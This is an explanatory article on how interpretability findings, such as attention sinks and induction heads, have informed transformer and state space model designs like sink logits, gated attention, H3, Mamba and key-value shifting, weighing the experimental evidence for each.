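# Using Interpretability Findings to Design Neural Network Architectures and Training Methods

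## How a finding about a model's insides can change its design

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the data. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so interpretability researchers try to recover parts of it. They look for places where the network represents some piece of information or carries out some computation, and they test each guess by altering those places and recording how the output changes. An interpretability finding is a claim that has been tested this way.

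Researchers mostly apply interpretability findings to existing models, which they monitor, edit or steer. They can also use the findings to build or train the next network differently. The Actionable Interpretability workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listed this as the third of six topics in its call for papers: "New model architectures, training paradigms or design choices informed by interpretability findings." An architecture is the plan of a network's layers and how they connect. A training paradigm covers things like the data and the objective. The phrase "informed by" is loose enough to include both designs derived from a finding and designs whose inventors got the idea elsewhere and cited the finding afterwards.

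### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant findings concern the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. For example, the baseline model in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a vocabulary of 65,664 tokens, 2,048 numbers per token, 24 layers, and a total of 1.2 billion parameters (the learned numbers).

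Each token's vector then passes through the layers. This running vector is the residual stream, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer updates. A layer has two blocks, attention and then a feed-forward network, and each block adds its result to what is already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer computes:

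x_new = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Because each block only adds its output to what came before, researchers can split a model's final prediction into contributions from separate parts. Much interpretability work depends on this.

Attention is where information moves between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads (32 in the baseline above). A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes:

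softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each of the head's query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each token's query matches every token's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and a mask removes the scores of later tokens so that the model cannot use them. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head takes the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens a head attends to, while the values and the output matrix determine what it copies from them. The weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. This matters for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much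 of a head's weight although their content is irrelevant.

The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector (to 5,632 numbers in the baseline), applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. The entries of the expanded vector are its neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network much harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can give each feature one of these directions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. A single neuron then helps represent many features.

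Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, but both can mislead when used to judge an architecture change. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function applied to each score separately, the loss on held-out text rose by only 2.4%, while average accuracy on twelve benchmark tasks fell by 16 percentage points.

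### Two different aims

People who change a model's design because of an interpretability finding may have either of two goals, which the literature does not always distinguish.

A designer can use a finding to make a model perform or train better. For example, if researchers find that many attention heads put most of their attention on an irrelevant first token, a designer might change the softmax so that a head can give every token almost no attention, hoping for lower loss or steadier training. A designer can also use a finding to make a model easier for people to understand. If superposition is the obstacle, a designer might train a network with most of its weights fixed at zero, hoping that the few remaining connections form circuits (small sets of parts that together do one identifiable job) that a person can follow. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*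 (2026) covers models like this, which are interpretable by design.

Changing a model's design to improve performance requires different evidence from changing it to make the model easier to understand. A performance claim fails if the new model has worse perplexity and no other improvement. Worse perplexity can be acceptable in a model built to be understood, if the gain in understanding is real and large enough to justify it. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, lists the two aims under separate headings in its *Call for Papers* (2026): architectural changes that make models more interpretable, and practical solutions that draw on interpretability insights.

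Efficiency may decide whether inherently interpretable models are widely used. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledged some progress on such models but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a later attempt to build larger ones.

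### How often findings lead to changes

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*, define the workshop's aim, actionable interpretability, as work producing insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They grade such work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to an exact implementation with code. Validation is whether anyone has tried the action and measured the effect. In architecture research, work that scored high on both might fully specify a change to a layer and include training runs that compare it with the ordinary layer.

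By their account, most existing work is low on both. Changes to design look rare even at the 2025 workshop, which had invited them in its call. Judging by the titles in its ICML programme, much of the workshop covered methods for reading or steering finished models, and only a few posters offered a different kind of network. Several of those were meant to aid understanding, such as concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts people can name.

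The main quantitative evidence comes from Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences on natural language processing, and surveyed 138 people in the field. Their findings are more mixed than the claim Orgad and colleagues cite them for, which is that most citations of interpretability papers do not credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Papers cite the influential interpretability work mostly as background, and 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any of it. But more than a third of the outside papers that were highly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods.

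That third is weaker support for redesigning networks than it sounds, because Mosbach and colleagues count as "interpretability and analysis" anything that deepens understanding of a model's behavior or its inner workings. Their examples of influence are new prompting methods that build on studies of example prompts, and bias-reduction methods that build on datasets of stereotypes, neither of which needs a finding about a model's insides. They also note that pre-training and architecture come up less often than bias and reasoning among the highly influenced papers, and 31% of their respondents thought interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models, the worst result of the five subfields surveyed. The study may also understate interpretability's influence, because it started from two conferences and may miss influential work that appeared at machine learning venues or as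 blog posts, where much of the research on circuits came out.

Whether the low numbers are a problem depends on what interpretability is for. The Google DeepMind team thinks, based on its own experience, that researchers need tasks with measurable outcomes to keep from fooling themselves. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are add-on networks meant to undo superposition by re-expressing a layer's activity in a much larger set of units, with only a few active at once. The team tracked how accurately and how sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed the activity, but later concluded that it had learned far more from trying them on actual tasks.

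*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied to that post with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had turned a decorative art into a useful one by grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into a better telescope, persuaded the Venetian Senate of its military value, and then pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look. A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was hardly idle, since he had astronomical questions in mind, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The argument still holds after that correction, because if nobody can tell in advance which findings will prove useful, a low count of applications today is weak evidence of what the findings are worth.

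Orgad and colleagues accept most of this and call curiosity-driven research vital, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. Bau's argument is about which research to do. It doesn't support the claim that a particular finding has already improved a particular architecture, which needs its own evidence.

### Judging a single case

Concreteness and validation do not settle such a claim. A precisely specified layer that lowers perplexity gets high grades on both, even if the finding played no part in its invention and does not explain why it works. Three more questions are necessary:

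1. Did the finding come before the design?
2. Does an ablation show that the mechanism in the finding produces the gain, and not extra parameters or another side effect?
3. Does the gain hold in large models?

A finding must come before a design to have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't prove influence. Orgad and colleagues' example for architecture design is the claim that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, directly influenced an architecture called Mamba. The discovery was published in 2022 and Mamba later, so influence is possible, but so is coincidence. Better evidence would be a design paper that gives the finding as the reason for a specific choice, or that reports the experiment the finding suggests. A finding that came after the design can still be valuable for explaining why the design works.

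An ablation removes or changes one part of a model and compares the result with an otherwise identical model. Machine learning researchers have long called for such tests. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe published improvements in language modelling that their inventors had credited to new architectures. When other researchers tuned the training settings of all the models equally well, a nearly unmodified design from 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss batch normalisation, a widely used layer that rescales a network's internal signals during training. Its inventors said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. Later work cast doubt on this explanation, and papers went on repeating it as fact. The layer helped whether or not the explanation was right, so a real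 gain is poor evidence for the explanation offered with it.

An ordinary ablation may not be enough, because a lower score after removing a new component shows that the component matters, but not that it matters for the stated reason. A stricter test would add the same number of parameters elsewhere, or fix the supposed problem in a different way and check whether the gain is the same. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. The original finding also has to be sound. BlackboxNLP now runs a special track on reproducibility, partly because some popular analysis methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

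Architecture changes in general have mostly produced small gains or none in controlled tests. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to the transformer in models of about 220 million parameters, and most of the reported gains vanished under equal conditions. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters (their count of 20 methods includes the baseline). Every model had the same data and training recipe, and compute per step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline. Six changes scored nominally better than the baseline, six scored worse, and seven were indistinguishable from it. After correction for the number of tests, two improvements remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points in average accuracy. Three baseline runs that differed only in their random seeds were up to 0.4 points apart. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two changes broke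 down on all three attempts, though nobody tuned the recipe for it and a different one might have worked.

Nobody chose these changes because they came from interpretability findings, so their success rate of two in nineteen is a useful base rate. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability can narrow the range of architecture changes worth trying. If it does, changes that start from a finding should succeed more often than that.

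Small experiments can also underestimate a change's benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the benefit of past improvements to language models at small scale, and found that a few changes account for most of the gains while many contribute little. It then examined whether the largest historical gains came from changes whose benefit grows with computing power. Such a change could look like noise at 1.2 billion parameters and still be worth having in a much larger model.

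## Attention sinks and changes to the attention layer

An attention head must distribute its full weight across tokens even when none of them is relevant. In most trained transformers, much of that weight then goes to the first token, which is often only a marker for the start of the text. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a 15-billion-parameter model. The first token received 46.7% of all attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

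The first token is a convenient place for unused attention weight, because every later token can attend to it and training can shrink its value vector. Weight on a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output, so a head that puts most of its weight on the first token leaves the residual stream roughly unchanged. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) found that in a 350-million-parameter model, the first token's value vectors were on average only 0.36 times as long as those of later tokens.

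Two experiments support this explanation. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't force attention weights to sum to one, and no sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters. (This change may greatly reduce accuracy, as a sigmoid did in Zhao and colleagues' model.) In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) changed only the training objective. Their models had about one million parameters and read sequences that ended in a question. Models that had to predict every token put 31.6% of their attention on the first token. Otherwise identical models that had to predict only the answer put 4.9% there and answered about equally well. Sinks therefore seem to come from having to produce an output at positions where a head has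 nothing useful to add.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023, while trying to run language models on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Rizwan and colleagues recount that perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Permanently keeping the first four tokens solved the problem, and the MIT HAN Lab, which developed the method, reports stable processing of more than 4 million tokens. In 2024 Sun and colleagues connected sinks to massive activations, a few entries in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. These outliers cause problems when a computer stores or multiplies numbers at low precision.

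In two proposals from 2023, the diagnosis did come before the design. Evan Miller pointed out that softmax attention always outputs something, and suggested adding one to the softmax denominator so that it can output nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to remove outliers so that they could compress models to low precision. Their title describes the method as "helping attention heads do nothing". They clipped the softmax or added a gate, and tested these changes on the text model BERT and on image models.

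### An extra term in the softmax

The sink logit replaces Miller's fixed one with exp(b), where b is a number that each head learns during training:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

The head's score for token j is s_j. Suppose a head scores three tokens at −2 each, so none of them is a good match. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it still gives each token a third of the weight, for a total of 1.00. With b = 0, which is Miller's version, the three tokens get a total of 0.29, and with b = 2 they get 0.05. If one of the three scored 5 instead, the total with b = 2 would be 0.95. The sink logit therefore reduces the total weight on the tokens only slightly when one of them is a strong match.

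*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) interprets both ordinary sinks and sink logits as hidden gates. Rearranging the formula above shows that a head with a sink logit outputs what ordinary softmax attention would, multiplied by σ(log Σ_k exp(s_k) − b), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When all the scores are low compared with b, the multiplier is close to zero. An ordinary sink whose value vector is zero scales the output in the same way, with the first token's score in place of b.

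OpenAI put a sink logit in every head of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the softmax assigns a weight to the sink along with the real tokens, and the model then discards that weight without scaling up the others. Some layers have a sliding window, so each token can attend only to recent tokens. The first token soon falls outside the window, but the sink logit stays available.

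Sink logits may help most in models with short attention windows. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses the gpt-oss design, and includes an ablation on a 32-billion-parameter model. With full attention in every layer, the model scored 57.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A hybrid that mixed full-attention layers with layers limited to the last 128 tokens scored 54.9, and the same hybrid with sink logits scored 58.3. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the scores were 54.7, 52.4 and 56.1, in the same order. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, the hybrid scored 36.9 with or without sink logits. These results suggest that sink logits can offset losses from a short window, though the comparison has only one score per model and no error bars. It also has no full-attention model with sink logits, so it doesn't show whether they improve full attention.

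*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found no clear benefit from sink logits in a different design, in which a learned selector picks the blocks of earlier text that each token attends to. When MiniMax's researchers added gpt-oss-style sink logits to a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, perplexity did not improve consistently and the first token still received much of the attention in several heads, so they left the sink logits out of the final model. The result may differ from Xiaomi's because MiniMax's selector could always pick the first block, and did so in every layer without being forced to. Heads could therefore already put unused attention weight on that block, whereas Xiaomi's 128-token window prevented later tokens from attending to it. Neither company tested this explanation directly.

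DeepSeek made the same choice as Xiaomi. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives each head a sink logit in both of the model's main kinds of attention, which read compressed blocks of earlier text along with a window of recent tokens. It credits gpt-oss and Xiao and colleagues for the idea, so the finding about sinks had a documented influence on the design of this large model.

### A gate on the head's output

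The output gate leaves the softmax alone and scales what comes out of it:

gated output = y ⊙ σ(xW)

Here y is the head's usual output, x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If σ(xW) is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

Qiu and colleagues began by studying gates, not attention sinks, because they had noticed that many architectures contained gates whose effect nobody had isolated. One earlier design used a gate to choose between several versions of a head. When they reduced it to a single version, leaving the gate nothing to choose, most of the gain remained. They then compared more than 30 variants of the 15-billion-parameter model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one, changing where the gate sits, what it multiplies and how it is computed. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which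 uses only part of its parameters (2.54 billion) for each token.

The best variant was a gate on each head's output, which lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The 201 million parameters it added do not explain this drop, because adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A version with a single multiplier per head added just 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792. The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, an ungated 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to converge, while the gated one trained normally. Perplexity improved less in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the full 3.5 trillion tokens, from 6.180 to 6.130.

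Only after these results did Qiu and colleagues turn to sinks, as part of an analysis of why gating works. They measured how much attention the first token received under different gates, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers:

| Change to the attention layer | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output gate, one multiplier per entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
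| Output gate, one multiplier per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output gate, same multipliers for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| Output gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |

The two gates that nearly eliminate the attention sink also give the lowest perplexity, but most of the improvement does not depend on eliminating the sink. Gating the values gives 78% of the best gate's improvement, even though the first token still receives 29.7% of attention. A gate that cannot go below 0.5, and so cannot silence a head, gives almost half of the improvement and leaves the sink almost unchanged. Gating the values also reduces massive activations by nearly 90%, so a model can have attention sinks without massive activations.

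The paper attributes the gain from gating mainly to nonlinearity, which has little to do with sinks. The value and output matrices are two consecutive linear steps, equivalent to a single linear step of limited capacity, so anything nonlinear between them makes the combination more expressive. In support of this, normalising each head's output lowered perplexity to 5.847 with almost no new parameters. The paper attributes the rest of the gain to sparsity, because the best gates are nearly closed most of the time (the average multiplier was 0.116).

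A strong sink makes the outputs at many positions vary together. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the gate weakens this shared pattern more than other patterns in the output. This helps explain why gating removes sinks, but it does not link their removal to lower perplexity.

The evidence that removing sinks is useful in itself comes from tests on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained both versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model to handle 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, which measures how well a model finds and uses information in a long input. The scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal, 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. When they stretched the models' position encoding to reach 128,000 tokens, the ungated model scored 31.7 at that length and the gated one 58.8. The stretching lowered the scores at 32,000 tokens to 37.9 for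 the ungated model and 72.9 for the gated one.

They hypothesize that the ungated model relies on sinks to regulate its attention, and that changing the position encoding disrupts the scores that keep the sinks in place. A gated model regulates its output through the gate, which the change does not directly affect. This is plausible, but the experiment compares only a model with a gate and one without. A third model with a gate on the values, which leaves much of the sink in place, would have been useful.

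One attempt to reproduce the gate's effect on sinks failed. When Rizwan and colleagues added an output gate to their models of about one million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. Across three ungated runs that differed only in random seed, the share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the drop could easily be noise. After 1,500 training steps the gates' average multiplier was still 0.686, so they had mostly stayed open. Rizwan and colleagues call the result inconclusive and warn against using tiny, briefly trained models to judge this mechanism.

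### Separating abstention from noise filtering

Wang argues that studies of gating disagree about its benefits because a gate can serve two purposes. It can let a head abstain (output almost nothing) when no earlier token is relevant, and it can filter noise out of the values that the head reads. Superposition makes such noise likely, since a value vector carries traces of features unrelated to the head's function, and attention's weighted average passes these on along with the signal.

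To measure the two separately, Wang trained models of four sizes from scratch, with three seeds each. A sink logit supplied abstention. A gate computed from each value vector, and applied to that same vector, supplied filtering. The table shows how much each lowered the loss, with standard errors:

| Parameters | Gain from sink logit | Further gain from adding the value gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
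| 50 million | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

Filtering's share of the combined gain rises from 16% at 10 million parameters to about half at 50 million and above. The share from a simpler gate, which depends only on the length of the value vector, rises from zero to 45% at 350 million. All of these gains are small, and even the combined gain at 350 million parameters is only about a 2% reduction in perplexity.

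The benefit of abstention at 350 million parameters is very uncertain. The three seeds gave gains of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, so nearly all of the average comes from one run. In the other two, filtering helped several times as much as abstention. The shares also depend on which part is added first. At 124 million parameters, the value gate alone lowered the loss by 0.0091, and adding a sink logit lowered it by only another 0.0015. In that order, abstention accounts for about a seventh of the combined gain instead of half. Wang calls the overlap between the two small, and it is in absolute terms, but at this size it makes up most of the sink logit's contribution.

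The sink logit's share of attention rose from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million, but it did not clearly help larger models more. Wang's explanation is that larger models without a sink logit get better at imitating it by giving the first token more attention and shrinking its value vector further. If so, a sink logit may add little to a large model whose heads can all see the first token, which would fit MiniMax's result. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 34% to 48% of attention goes to the sink logits, but this does not show how much worse the model would be without them.

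A separate test supports the idea that abstention and filtering protect a model in different ways. Wang corrupted the shortest value vectors in the trained 124-million-parameter models by mixing in unrelated ones. At a moderate dose, the loss rose by 0.110 in the ordinary model, 0.021 in the model with a sink logit and 0.029 in the one with a value gate. The sink logit helped because it reduced the attention going to the corrupted values (20%, against 36% without it). In a model with the simpler, length-based gate, even more attention went to the corrupted values (44%), yet the loss rose by only 0.042, so the gate itself must have removed some of the noise. At higher doses that gate did worse than no gate, because the added noise made the vectors long enough to pass through it.

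Wang's scheme does not fit all of Qiu and colleagues' results. In their 15-billion-parameter model, an output gate with one multiplier per head achieved 88% of the best gate's gain, even though it can silence a whole head but not individual noisy values. The gate that could never go below 0.5 could not silence a head, yet it achieved almost half of the best gate's gain. These percentages add up to well over 100, so the gates' benefits must overlap considerably at that size.

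### Whether models need sinks

Some researchers think sinks are useful and that removing them could do harm. Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep a model from mixing too much information between tokens. Their example is a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. Researchers have also found that a circuit in a weight-sparse model uses a sink as a threshold.

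*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of behavior, using a task in which the model reads a sequence with one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model can only get its error close to zero by putting nearly all of its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

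The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model puts sizeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. The value vectors of those tokens must then be close to zero to keep the output there. But the model has to average the same value vectors at the trigger, and if they are close to zero, it cannot distinguish different tokens. It must therefore put the weight on a token whose content never matters. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position.

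The theorem covers any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount. It does not cover attention with a sink logit, which lets that sum approach zero, and Ran-Milo explicitly exempts gated attention. Ran-Milo also showed that attention that sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest, without softmax's normalisation, solves the task perfectly and puts no weight on the start marker. The task therefore requires a way to output nothing, and the model needs the first token for this only when the architecture provides no other way.

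Training experiments support this. When Qiu and colleagues added an output gate to their models, sinks largely disappeared and performance improved. Wang reports that Sun and colleagues found the same in 2026 with a 7-billion-parameter model and concluded that a sink is an implicit gate, which a model stops using when it has an explicit one.

That may not hold for every sink. Wang also describes work by Fesser and colleagues (2026), who distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that spread information to many tokens. They expect gates to replace only the first kind. For the second, they suggest registers, which are extra learned tokens where a model can store shared information. Adding a gate could therefore remove something useful if it also discouraged the second kind, though Qiu and colleagues' benchmark scores show no sign of this.

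### Output gates in released models

Most of Qiu's co-authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next adopted the gate. Other developers have since used it in much larger models. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, lists gated attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. The configuration file, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, confirms that the gate in those 24 layers is applied to the attention output.

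According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot replaced the attention in those 24 layers in November 2026 with sparse attention that reads at most 2,048 selected positions per token, but kept the layers gated. Raschka also lists gated attention in Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. These models show that gated attention can be trained at a scale far beyond Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Measuring how much the gate contributes at that scale would require training an ungated model of the same size on the same data.

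## Induction heads, grokking and changes to layers and training

An induction head makes a model more likely to predict B after the sequence A B ... A, where A and B are any two tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this effect in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. As induction heads formed, models became better at completing "Dursley" from its first letters, because the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

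### Why induction takes two layers

The usual induction circuit needs one head in each of two layers. When the sequence A B first appears, a head in the earlier layer attends from B to A and adds information about A to B's residual stream. In the later layer, B's key can then reflect A, while its value still represents B. When A appears again, its query matches that key, so the induction head attends to B and copies it. In a one-layer model, B's key depends on B alone, so the second A's query can't match it to the earlier A.

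Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short window early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, models become much better at using context. They measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, a difference that grows from under 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models develop neither the heads nor the improvement. This suggests that the heads cause the improvement, but a common cause, such as a general ability to combine layers, could explain both.

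To test the link, they let each head mix every token's key with the key of the token before it:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own α. If σ(α) is close to zero, B's key is A's key, and a single layer is enough. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" developed the improvement, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The finding led directly to this change, which was meant to test the finding rather than to build a better model. Olsson and colleagues consider the experiment weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

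### State space models built around recall

A state space model carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, which makes long texts much cheaper to process than with attention. In older versions the update is the same at every token:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i,  y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input, x_i the memory and y_i the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. These models were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which they connect to Olsson and colleagues' work. In the induction task, a marker appears in the middle of a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the input is a list of pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1, followed by the letter a again, and the model must output 2.

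Two older designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that the designs lacked two abilities, recording what comes after a particular token and comparing tokens far apart. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ long(shift(K) ⊙ V)

The shift memory holds the last few tokens, and the long memory can hold information for the rest of the sequence. In the example above, when the model reads 2, the shift memory supplies the preceding a. Multiplying the a and the 2 together stores the 2 in the long memory only because a came just before it. When a appears again at the end, multiplying by Q retrieves the 2. The shift memory thus replaces the earlier of the two heads in the transformer's circuit.

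The table shows accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for models of about 125 million parameters. The last column is for hybrids in which two of the twelve layers use attention.

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
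| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 closes most of the gap to the transformer, and the paper documents how the tasks led to the design. But in the hybrid models, which include two attention layers that can perform induction themselves, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.2. This fits the diagnosis that the older layers lacked recall. It also means that H3's special structure adds little to a model that already has some attention, as Kimi K3 and many other recent models do.

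Fu and colleagues trained H3 hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an existing transformer of the same size. They did not train a Gated State Spaces hybrid at that size, so the comparison does not show whether H3's recall mechanism caused the gain.

### Did induction heads influence Mamba?

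Orgad and colleagues trace Mamba, a later and much better-known state space model, to induction heads. They point to its "selective state updates", which make B, C and a step size depend on the current token, so the model can store one token and ignore the next.

The Mamba paper partly supports their claim. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, say that they built on intuition from two synthetic tasks, one of them induction. The other, selective copying, asks a model to remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler. It descends from an older memory test for recurrent networks and owes nothing to interpretability. It also shows the need for selection more directly, since an older layer scored 18.3% on it and the same layer with selection scored 97.0%. For the exact form of the step size, Gu and Dao cite a connection to the gates in recurrent networks. In the simplest case, their update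 reduces to such a gate:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

A gate g_t near zero keeps the old memory, and one near 1 replaces it with the current input.

Gu and Dao also used induction to test the finished model, Mamba. They trained a two-layer version on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still solved the task perfectly at more than a million tokens. No other model they tested worked beyond twice its training length. They attribute Mamba's result to its selective layer.

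In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of models trained on associative recall. They found that Mamba performs induction on this task through its short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, rather than through its state space layer. Mamba's block is a simplified version of H3's, and its short convolution goes back to H3's shift memory. The best-documented path from induction heads to Mamba therefore runs through H3 and the short convolution, a component that Orgad and colleagues do not mention.

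Arora and colleagues also report that H3 fails at associative recall, although Fu and colleagues had measured 99.8% accuracy. Fu and colleagues' test used only 20 tokens and a vocabulary of ten, so it may have been too easy to reveal the weakness.

### Shifting keys and values in a transformer

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, apply the finding to transformers. Their change resembles smeared keys, but it also mixes the values, and the weights can take any size or sign:

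new K_i = α₁K_i + α₂K_{i−1}
new V_i = β₁V_i + β₂V_{i−1}

Suppose a head learns α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. Then B carries A's key and B's own value. When A appears again, its query matches the key stored at B and the head returns B's value, so a single layer performs induction. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer can represent an idealised induction head exactly. The change adds four learned parameters for each pair of key and value heads.

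In a toy test with 8,000 different tokens, an ordinary one-layer transformer could hardly learn induction, but one with shifting learned it perfectly and faster than an ordinary two-layer model. In a second test, the model had to memorise which token follows a given pair. Shifting gave no advantage there, as the theory predicts, because this kind of memorisation does not require induction.

Baichuan, the company where Xu and colleagues worked, then trained larger models with and without the change. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 36.45 without the change and 38.57 with it. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it was 38.06 without the change and 38.83 with it. These averages are noisy. The 2.9-billion-parameter model without the change gained 2.4 points in its last 80 billion tokens, more than the final difference between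 the two models. The modified models' lead also narrowed during training, from 4.0 to 2.1 points at the smaller size and from 1.3 to 0.8 at the larger.

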